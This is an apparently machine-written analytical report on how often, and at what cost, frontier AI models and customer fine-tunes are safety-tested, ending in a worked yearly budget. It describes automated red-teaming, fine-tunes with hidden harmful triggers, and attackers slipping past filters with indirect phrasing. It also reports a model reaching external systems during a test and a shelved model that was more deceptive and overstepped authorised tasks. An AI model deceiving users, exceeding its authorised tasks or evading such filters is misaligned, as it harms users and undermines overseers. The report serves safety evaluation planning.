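OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says models now change too often for a thorough study each time. It combines "scalable evaluations", which are mostly automated and can keep up with frequent releases, with periodic "deep dives", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies and check whether the automated results are right. This resembles the double sampling described earlier. The framework sets no interval between deep dives.

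The tests check for two levels of capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs strong safeguards before release if it reaches High, and even during development if it reaches Critical.

OpenAI's review requirement covers every new frontier model it plans to release. It also covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, which OpenAI can only detect by running at least a cheap test on every update. Major changes in how people can use an existing model count too, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The decision to offer fine-tuning can therefore trigger a review, but each customer's fine-tune doesn't. Customers' fine-tunes went through an automated check for 13 categories of harm.

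This approach works better for capabilities than for safeguards. An update or fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable, and a test for new capabilities alone would miss the change.

OpenAI's testing of its Astra model is an example of escalation. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. This system can work even if the cheap and expensive tests give different results, as long as the cheap ones detect a possible risk early enough.

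eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Google's thresholds and automated attackers

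Google DeepMind also started with numerical triggers, aiming in its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a full risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework has no separate trigger for customers' fine-tunes.

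Google also sets alert thresholds below the level of capability it considers dangerous. If a model crosses one, a later version might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, and Google planned more frequent cyber tests in response. Unlike a fixed schedule, this approach adds tests where the last result was worrying.

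Google relies heavily on automation to test for everyday safety problems. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes automated red-teaming as a game between a group of attacker models and the Gemini model under test. The attackers send ordinary-language requests and can't see the target's weights. Judge models score the replies, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. The attackers look for unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones, so a version of Gemini can't do well just by refusing more requests. Google uses this system during development, when the team can still fix the problems it finds. The automated attacks supplement human red-teaming and fixed test sets.

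### Comparing scores across releases

Comanici and colleagues warn that Google's safety scores aren't comparable with those in earlier reports because the company has revised its tests. A reader who sees the harm rate fall from one report to the next therefore can't tell whether the fall is due to the model or the test. Revising the tests is still sensible, since an old test may have a poor judge or prompts that every model now passes.

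A developer can solve this by running the old model on the new test. OpenAI does something similar. It explains in the card for the GPT-5.6 preview that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in previous cards. This makes comparisons within one card fairer, although the older model may not be quite the one OpenAI first released. Testing two models also doubles the marginal cost. That hardly matters for an automated test at a few dollars per model, but repeating a $20,000 expert campaign on a model the company is about to replace would be expensive.

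The preview card reports results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. A single score could hide a problem that appears only when the model thinks for longer. A five-point curve requires about five times as many answers, and each answer takes more computation at the higher levels.

Developers can share some of the testing work across related models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A developer that puts a smaller model in the same category as its flagship doesn't need to prove that the smaller one is less dangerous. But OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, so it still has to test them on each model, since an attack that fails on Sol might work on Luna.

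### Europe's lighter route

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The Act sets no minimum number of days or trials.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the regulator at least every six months.

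The Code lets a developer skip the independent external evaluation it would otherwise expect if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must have no reason to believe that other differences have increased the risk.

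Of these rules, this one comes closest to letting a cheap test replace an expensive one. The benchmark condition works well for a smaller or weaker version of a tested model, but less well for an update that makes the model easier to jailbreak without changing its abilities, since the benchmark scores would stay the same. Whether the second condition catches the problem depends on what the developer has looked for. A company that ran no adaptive attacks on the new version might honestly have no reason to think the risk had risen.

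### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties in Europe. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

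Almost no ordinary fine-tune comes near this. Suppose a developer trained a base model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. The customer's training covers

5,000 × 500 × 3 = 7.5 million tokens.

Each token takes about the same amount of computation in both cases, so the fine-tune uses about one two-millionth of the original compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the customer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Yet the fine-tuning experiments showed that a thousand harmless-looking examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold therefore doesn't separate safe fine-tunes from unsafe ones, though it may be a reasonable way to spare small companies from heavy paperwork.

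California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer initially decides whether an update counts. Like the European rule, it excludes almost all customers' fine-tunes, in this case because few people outside the largest companies have a model of that size to modify.

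A future law might set a minimum time for testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, according to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). That would leave time for several expert campaigns of two or three weeks each. If the same pause applied to small updates, it would use up the two-month interval between DeepSeek's releases, so a workable law would need its own definition of a new model.

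### The model OpenAI didn't release

Safety tests can lead a developer to shelve a model before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch that October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

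The version number suggests an update to GPT-6 Astra rather than a new generation, although OpenAI hasn't published how much the model changed. A rule triggered only by a large rise in compute or capability might not have required a full test. The problem was also in the model's behaviour, which can get worse while its capabilities stay the same or improve. This is a good argument for running at least some alignment tests on every version, however small the change looks.

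It's harder to tell from this case which tests are worth paying for. The public accounts don't establish whether a cheap automated test found the problem or it took weeks of expert work. They also don't give the pass mark or the model's scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. And we can't tell from one shelved model how many unsafe versions passed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company therefore had to test at least two versions before it had one it was willing to release, and the failed version brought in no revenue from the planned launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. For a flagship model, a delay of a few weeks could easily cost more than the tests.

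Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company says it wants its safety and security measures to catch up with the pace of development. Unlike OpenAI's decision, the pause applies to a whole class of models, and Anthropic didn't present it as the result of one failed test.

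### What the public record leaves out about spending

None of these policies or system cards gives the cost of testing a release. Anthropic's current policy makes one executive responsible for ensuring "sufficient resources" but doesn't specify an amount. Its earlier policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it expects from real attackers. The new requirement may be a better standard, since a fixed percentage could be far too much for one risk and too little for another, but outsiders can't use it to work out a budget.

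Published cost figures usually cover something other than testing. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring watches models while they work, so its cost grows with use, whereas the cost of testing grows with the number of versions. The two can partly replace each other, because a company that can catch bad behaviour quickly may accept less certainty before launch. The monitoring cost alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has made that trade.

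Hours of work are a little more informative. 智东西 reported that people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on one of Anthropic's bug bounties for its biological safeguards. They found a serious jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. At the $150 an hour used earlier, that much expert time would cost $64,500. Anthropic may have paid much less or much more, because bounty participants earn money only for what they find. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's own staff and computing.

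The missing figures make it hard to judge the argument for testing less often. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 so that its teams could do better tests, which implies that the effort saved would go into quality. The published policies are consistent with a company running half as many assessments and spending twice as much on each, which would keep its yearly testing budget the same, or spending the same on each, which would cut the budget in half.

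## A yearly testing budget worked out in numbers

The costs in the earlier sections are enough to work out a yearly testing budget for a hypothetical provider. Each year it puts out 4 major releases and 40 minor updates, and its customers make 5,000 fine-tunes, for a total of 5,044 models.

### Three levels of testing

Every model gets a fixed test of 1,000 prompts. The provider compares each fine-tune with its base model, and each release or update with its predecessor, prompt by prompt. The comparison adds almost no cost because the provider can reuse the older model's stored answers. The prompts cover every language that customers use. Some are harmless, so that the provider can detect when the judge is reacting to a new style of answer.

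An automated attacker then runs an adaptive search on all releases and updates, every fine-tune that the fixed test flags, and a random 5% of the other fine-tunes. It makes up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals.

Human experts test the major releases and any other change that adds a dangerous capability, such as a new tool for running code, or removes a safeguard, such as by loosening a filter. The budget assumes that 10 of the 40 updates add such a capability or remove a safeguard.

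For the fixed test, the unit cost comes from published prices. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 1,000, including the model's reasoning. The judge reads 2,000 tokens, about as many as in the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, and writes 100. If the judge costs the same per token as the target, one answer costs

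(200 + 2,000) × $0.000002 + (1,000 + 100) × $0.00001 ≈ $0.015,

or about $15 for 1,000 prompts. Some tests use several judges to reduce errors. The automated search in *AutoRISE* (2026) had three judges score every answer, and judging took 54% to 72% of the money. Three judges would raise the cost of this fixed test to about $25 per model.

Each try in the adaptive search costs more because the attacker has to read the earlier replies and write a new attack. The budget uses 10 cents per try, close to what FAR.AI paid. The other figures are assumptions, some based on earlier evidence.

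| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Human review after each adaptive search | 1 hour |
| Expert campaign | 120 hours, with 20 attempts an hour |
| Cost of an expert's time | $150 an hour |
| Good fine-tunes that the fixed test wrongly flags | 5% |
| Fine-tunes that are seriously degraded | 1% |
| Seriously degraded fine-tunes that the fixed test catches | 80% |
| Yearly upkeep of prompts, judge and attacker | 1,000 hours and $50,000 of computing |

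"Seriously degraded" means that the fine-tune helps with many harmful requests that its base model would refuse.

The search should use the lowest reasoning level customers can select. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher levels, so testing at the highest level could make a product look safer than it is for many of its users.

### The bill

If 1% of the 5,000 fine-tunes are seriously degraded, 50 are bad and 4,950 are good. The fixed test catches 40 of the bad ones and wrongly flags about 248 of the good ones, so about 288 go on to the adaptive search. A 5% sample of the remaining 4,712 adds another 236, and the releases and updates add 44.

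| | Models | Attempts | Computing | Expert hours | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed test | 5,044 | 5,044,000 | $75,660 | 0 | $75,660 |
| Adaptive search | 568 | 2,840,000 | $284,000 | 568 | $369,200 |
| Expert campaigns | 14 | 33,600 | $3,360 | 1,680 | $255,360 |
| Upkeep | – | – | $50,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | 7,917,600 | $413,020 | 3,248 | $900,220 |

The whole programme costs about $900,000 a year, or $178 per model, and employs about two people full time. The number of attempts for the adaptive search is an upper limit, since the search can move on from a goal once it succeeds.

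Giving every model all three tests would cost about $95.6 million, or 106 times as much. It would also take 611,000 expert hours a year, the work of about 360 people, and few companies could find that many skilled red-teamers at any price. The expert campaigns account for 96% of the cost. Running only the two automated tests on every model would cost about $3.6 million, including upkeep and an hour of review per search.

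The budget is least adequate for major releases, where one 120-hour campaign has to cover every kind of harm, even though a new version can improve in biology and get worse in chemistry, as Grok's did. Running a separate campaign for each of FAR.AI's five domains would add 16 campaigns and about $292,000 a year. For a company with 5,000 paying fine-tuning customers, that is probably worth the cost.

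### The ten fine-tunes that get through

The fixed test misses 10 of the 50 bad fine-tunes. The random sample includes each of them with a probability of 5%, so on average it finds

10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The chance that the provider finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so in most years all ten reach customers. To raise that chance to 95%, the provider would have to search 26% of the unflagged fine-tunes. This would cost about $640,000 more, and the provider would still miss most of the ten.

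This assumes the adaptive search detects every bad fine-tune it tests. If it missed one in ten, it would also wrongly clear about 4 of the 40 that the fixed test had caught.

The random sample is an expensive way to find bad fine-tunes, at about $307,000 each, but the provider needs it to check the fixed test. If a year's sample turned up five bad fine-tunes instead of the expected zero or one, the provider would know that the catch rate was far below 80% or that bad fine-tunes were much more common than it had thought. A clean sample is less informative because, by the rule of three, finding none in 236 is compatible with up to about 60 bad ones among the 4,712.

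The 80% catch rate may be optimistic, especially if some customers are malicious. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested eight kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tune whose training data passed ordinary moderation. An AI agent used various tools to audit each one and scored its risk from 0 to 10. When the agent could only run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, it caught 29.4% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 5% false-alarm rate. Many of these models behave well on ordinary prompts and become dangerous only when the user knows how to trigger the harmful behaviour.

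The agent did much better with access to the training data, because it could work out from the examples what to test. With all its tools, it caught 60.1% at the same false-alarm rate and 56.2% at a 1% rate. But the 1% figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless fine-tunes, so the rate in practice could easily be several times higher.

An accidentally degraded fine-tune should be easier to catch with a fixed test, because it has no hidden trigger. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected the damage in Korean with 291 harmful prompts, for each of three random seeds. Running 1,000 prompts in the right languages would therefore catch many accidents, but it would miss a weakness that only a cleverly written attack exposes.

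### Which assumption matters most

The number of bad fine-tunes that reach customers is

fine-tunes × share that are bad × (1 − catch rate) × (1 − share sampled).

In the main budget, this is 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 9.5. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Bad fine-tunes that reach customers | Yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.5 | $900,000 |
| Catch rate of 95% | 2.4 | $900,000 |
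| Catch rate of 60% | 19.0 | $890,000 |
| Catch rate of 29.4% | 33.5 | $880,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 9.5 | $780,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | 9.5 | $1,360,000 |
| 0.1% of fine-tunes bad | 1.0 | $880,000 |
| 5% of fine-tunes bad | 47.5 | $990,000 |

The catch rate has the largest effect on how many bad fine-tunes get through. Lowering it by a tenth, from 80% to 72%, lets through 40% more, while raising the share of bad fine-tunes by a tenth lets through only 10% more. The false-alarm rate doesn't change how many get through, but it has the largest effect on cost. The share of bad fine-tunes is the most uncertain of the three because no provider has published it, and a provider can do little to change it except screen data or customers.

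A lower catch rate also reduces spending slightly, because the provider pays for fewer searches. A manager who looked only at spending would see a small improvement, even though the number of dangerous models in use had more than tripled.

The cheapest way to find more bad fine-tunes is therefore to improve the first test. Suppose all 50 were of the deliberate kind that Egler and colleagues studied, and the fixed test caught 29.4% of them. Adding an auditing agent with access to the training data would catch about 15 more. An audit that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $1.20 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, plus about $5 for the benchmark. Auditing all 5,000 fine-tunes would cost about $31,000, and searching the extra 15 would cost about $10,000. Each additional bad fine-tune would therefore cost roughly $2,700 to find, less than a hundredth of the cost with the random sample.

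The provider could also lower the score at which the fixed test raises a flag. In the same study, allowing 5% false alarms instead of 1% raised the benchmark's catch rate from 19.4% to 29.4%. With 50 bad fine-tunes, that would find 5 more but require about 200 extra searches, at a cost of $26,000 for each additional bad fine-tune found.

### When to escalate

The provider should write its escalation rules before it sees any results, so that a launch date can't influence them. For the fixed test, a rule might use the prompt-by-prompt comparison with the base model. If the outcome changed on 40 prompts, the rule could flag the fine-tune when at least 26 of the changes were for the worse. This threshold would produce a false alarm about 4% of the time.

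Fine-tunes that are too risky to share a test, such as those whose training data the provider can't inspect, should go to the adaptive search regardless of their scores.

False alarms hurt customers as well as the provider. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a fine-tune for planning data analysis had failed the company's safety test. The customer retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed, using the same seed and parameters, and the result also failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying. The invented provider would cause about 248 such delays a year, or roughly five a week, so it should search flagged fine-tunes quickly.

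Repeating the fixed test with fresh prompts on all 288 flagged fine-tunes, to clear false alarms, would cost about $4,300. If errors on the two tests were independent, this would clear all but about 12 of the 248 good ones and save roughly $150,000 in searches. But because the second test has the same 80% catch rate, it would also clear 8 of the 40 bad ones, nearly doubling the number that get through.

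The errors probably aren't independent either, because a judge that misclassifies answers in a fine-tune's style on one set of prompts will tend to do so on the next. After Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned their model, the judge flagged 4.4 percentage points more of its Chinese answers to harmful requests, but 7.5 points more of its Chinese answers to harmless ones. False alarms caused by the new style could account for the whole rise on harmful requests. Comparing the two kinds of prompt therefore identifies false alarms better than running more prompts of the same kind.

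*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes three ways to keep the cost of the adaptive search down. The tester first checks whether the target has the ability being attacked, and sends at most one light probe if it doesn't. The attacker starts with cheap, mild attempts and moves to heavier ones only after a refusal. It stops looking for a given type of weakness once it confirms one example. This last rule suits a release decision, but a team that wants to fix the model may need more examples.

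Whether to call in experts should depend mainly on the possible harm. If a highly capable model gains access to laboratory equipment, an $18,000 campaign is worth running even if the automated search found nothing, because the search may not include the attacks that matter for the new equipment. A small model that gives rude answers isn't worth that expense, even if every attack on it succeeds. The same rule applies to customer requests for fine-tunes without the usual safeguards, each of which adds another campaign to the budget.

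### When an earlier result still applies

The budget already relies on inherited results, because 30 of the 40 updates don't get an expert campaign. The provider assumes that what experts found on the last major release still holds for these updates, which saves about $547,000 a year. Inheriting fixed-test results for 3,000 fine-tunes that closely resemble others would save only $45,000, and the provider could miss one that behaves differently.

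A new version should inherit the expert campaign's result from a tested version only if it meets three conditions. It must have the same safeguards, tools and permissions as the tested version. It must show no deterioration on the fixed test and adaptive search. The expert campaign must also have covered the way people will use the new version, including the language they will use. A version that changes only the tone of the system prompt could meet all three conditions, but one that adds a web-browsing tool would fail the first.

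FAR.AI's results show that carrying over an older model's test result can work for some developers and fail for others. Its search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the newer flagships from the same companies, so the older results would have held for the newer models, at least for those attacks. But the random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in its predecessor, so carrying over the older Grok result would have been wrong.

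Inherited results should also expire. The provider could set a limit of six months, similar to some developers' current intervals, and end it early when someone discovers an important new attack, since an old clean result doesn't cover attacks that nobody had tried. Rechecking every model can be inexpensive because the provider can replay the new attack without repeating the search that found it. *AutoRISE* spent $115.85 on two automated searches, after which testing another model with the results cost $1 to $3. At that price, checking all 5,000 fine-tunes would cost $5,000 to $15,000.

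### Why some prompts should stay secret

Customers whose fine-tuned models fail a safety test need to know why. OpenAI tells them in which categories of harm the model fell below its standard and suggests using this information to choose what to retrain. Microsoft names the harmful categories it finds in training data. This helps an honest customer, but a malicious one can use it to adjust a fine-tune until it passes. If the provider also revealed the prompts, the customer could train the model to refuse only those prompts.

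Repeated submissions are a problem even when the prompts stay secret. Suppose a bad fine-tune has a 20% chance of passing each time, and each result is independent. After five submissions, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A fine-tune resubmitted after failing the fixed test should therefore go straight to the adaptive search, even if it passes the second time.

The provider could keep 700 of its 1,000 prompts for several years, to make long-term comparisons, and replace the other 300 every three months. It should keep all of them out of training. Each time it replaces prompts, it has to run the base models on the new ones to keep the comparison fair, but at 1.5 cents per answer, 300 prompts cost only $4.50 per base model. The main expense is writing and checking good prompts, so the budget includes 1,000 hours for upkeep.

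The adaptive search needs similar protection, so the provider should include an attacker that it hasn't used in training.

### More tests or shared safeguards

A provider can also spend money on safeguards that cover every fine-tune at once. For example, a filter on requests and answers can block harm from an unsafe fine-tune that passed its tests. The filter's cost depends on how much people use the models, while the cost of testing depends on the number of models.

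Suppose the filter runs on a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI prices at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10 for each request, it costs about $105 per million requests. If the 5,000 fine-tunes average a million requests a year each, filtering them all costs about $525,000 a year. Extending the adaptive search to every fine-tune would add about $2.9 million to the main budget. The filter is cheaper than a $650 search for any fine-tune that gets fewer than about six million requests a year.

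If the filter blocked 90% of the harmful answers, it would prevent most of the damage from the 9.5 bad fine-tunes that get through. It would also help when someone jailbreaks a good fine-tune, which no test of the fine-tune can prevent. But filters also block some legitimate requests, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would stop about five million of them a year.

Because all 5,000 fine-tunes share the filter, one method of getting past it could work on all of them. The provider should therefore spend much of its expert time attacking the filter and run a new campaign whenever it changes. Five campaigns, one for each domain, would cost about $91,000, less than testing six fine-tunes individually in all five domains.

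Filters don't help when people can download the model's weights, because they can run the model without the filter. Filters are also less reliable at catching harmful content when it is disguised, as it was in some of the malicious fine-tunes in the auditing study. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers can often get past text filters with indirect phrasing, and that harmful intent may be spread over several messages. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions will also miss subtler failures, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure programs or an agent that deletes the wrong files.

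FAR.AI therefore recommends several layers of defense, including monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity. It notes that the most robust systems it tested appear to have taken more than a year of work on such layers, so a smaller provider can't expect to match them quickly. Providers may also need to check monitors that read internal activity on individual fine-tunes, because fine-tuning changes that activity.

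A provider that runs the training can also add protection during it. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 of the base model's own refusals to the training data, which increased the number of training examples by about 13%. This reduced the damage in Korean more than a specialised training method did, though that method had cut the rise from 12.7 points to 4.4. However, the model also refused more harmless requests. This repair makes sense for accidental damage, but a customer deliberately training away refusals could overcome it by adding more harmful examples.

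For this provider, the filter is a better use of the next $500,000 than more adaptive searches. The provider still needs the fixed test, because if a fine-tune produces ten times as many harmful answers as before, a filter that stops 90% of them will also let through ten times as many as before.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

The lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold per year, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the average fall as 47% per quarter, which compounds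 to about 13-fold over a year.

The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. None of the five benchmarks measures the cost of finding a jailbreak.

Testers also can't take full advantage of this trend, because they have to run the model they are testing and pay its price, while someone who only wants last year's performance can switch to a cheaper model. Flagship prices have fallen much more slowly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports a 20% cut, from $10 to $8 per million tokens read and from $50 to $40 per million written. The attacker and the judge can run on cheaper models if those are good enough.

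*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 52%. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens. The table applies these measures to the invented provider's computing costs for the following year and leaves expert wages unchanged.

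| Fall in computing costs | Computing | Total budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, as for completed tasks | $413,000 | $900,000 |
| 20%, as for Anthropic's new models | $330,000 | $818,000 |
| 52%, as for quality-adjusted prices | $199,000 | $686,000 |
| 13-fold, as for a given benchmark score | $32,000 | $519,000 |

Even if computing were free, wages would still cost $487,000. The provider that fully tests every model would save less than 4% if computing costs fell by a factor of 13, because it spends almost all its testing budget on experts.

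The cost of expert time is more likely to rise than fall. The UK AI Security Institute took about 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. If this provider's campaigns only doubled in length, the extra wages would cancel two-thirds of the saving from a 13-fold fall in computing costs. Automated searches also have to run longer as models become harder to break, and the right length depends on the type of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to fivefold between categories of harm, so the same limit of 100 tries may be more than enough for one category and far too low for another.

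Attackers benefit from lower prices too. At 10 cents a try, the provider's search of 5,000 tries covers roughly what an attacker could do with $500. If the price falls 13-fold, the same search costs about $38, but an attacker with $500 can make 65,000 tries. The provider would still have to spend $500 to cover that many.

Cheaper computing would still let the provider test more of its fine-tunes. At $38 each, it could run the adaptive search on all 5,044 models for about $194,000. Having people review only the 300 or so most worrying results would add $45,000, bringing the total to about $239,000, less than the $369,200 it now spends on searching 568 models. This would test every fine-tune against an automated attacker with a $38 budget, but not against one with a $500 budget.
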